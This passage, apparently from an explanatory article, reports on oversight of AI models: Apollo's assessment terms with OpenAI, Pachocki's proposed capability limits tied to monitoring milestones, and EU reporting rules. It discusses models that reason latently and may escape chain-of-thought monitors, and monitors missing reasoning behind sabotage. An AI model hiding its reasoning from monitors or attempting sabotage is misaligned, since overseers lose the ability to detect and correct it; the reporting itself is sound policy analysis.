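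Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo's assessors can interview. This is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. But Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just to hide a bad result, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

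The larger limitation for the bet is that these assessments aren't a condition of release. Even if Apollo concluded that OpenAI would probably miss the reasoning behind a sabotage attempt, the published terms wouldn't stop OpenAI from deploying the model.

### Proposed rules and existing commitments

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a rule that nearly reverses the bet. Developers would agree on limits to how powerful their models can become, and would not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Altman supported the idea. One milestone Pachocki has in mind is a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence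 Metric* (2026). He hasn't settled exactly what developers would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. This makes some sense because better prediction during pretraining also helps models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining. His main example, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, is that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. The same could be true of continuous thoughts. A company might add them after pretraining, stay within the limits and still lose most of the written reasoning, so such an agreement would need a separate rule on architecture.

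Pachocki argued in September that voluntary commitments should become widely mandated safety bars, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Existing agreements are weaker. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Altman sees the proposed limits as a way to further the accord's goals.

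Europe has a more formal reporting requirement. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of outside evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that people outside the company can judge the work. For a model that reasons latently, those samples would include none of the reasoning between input and output.
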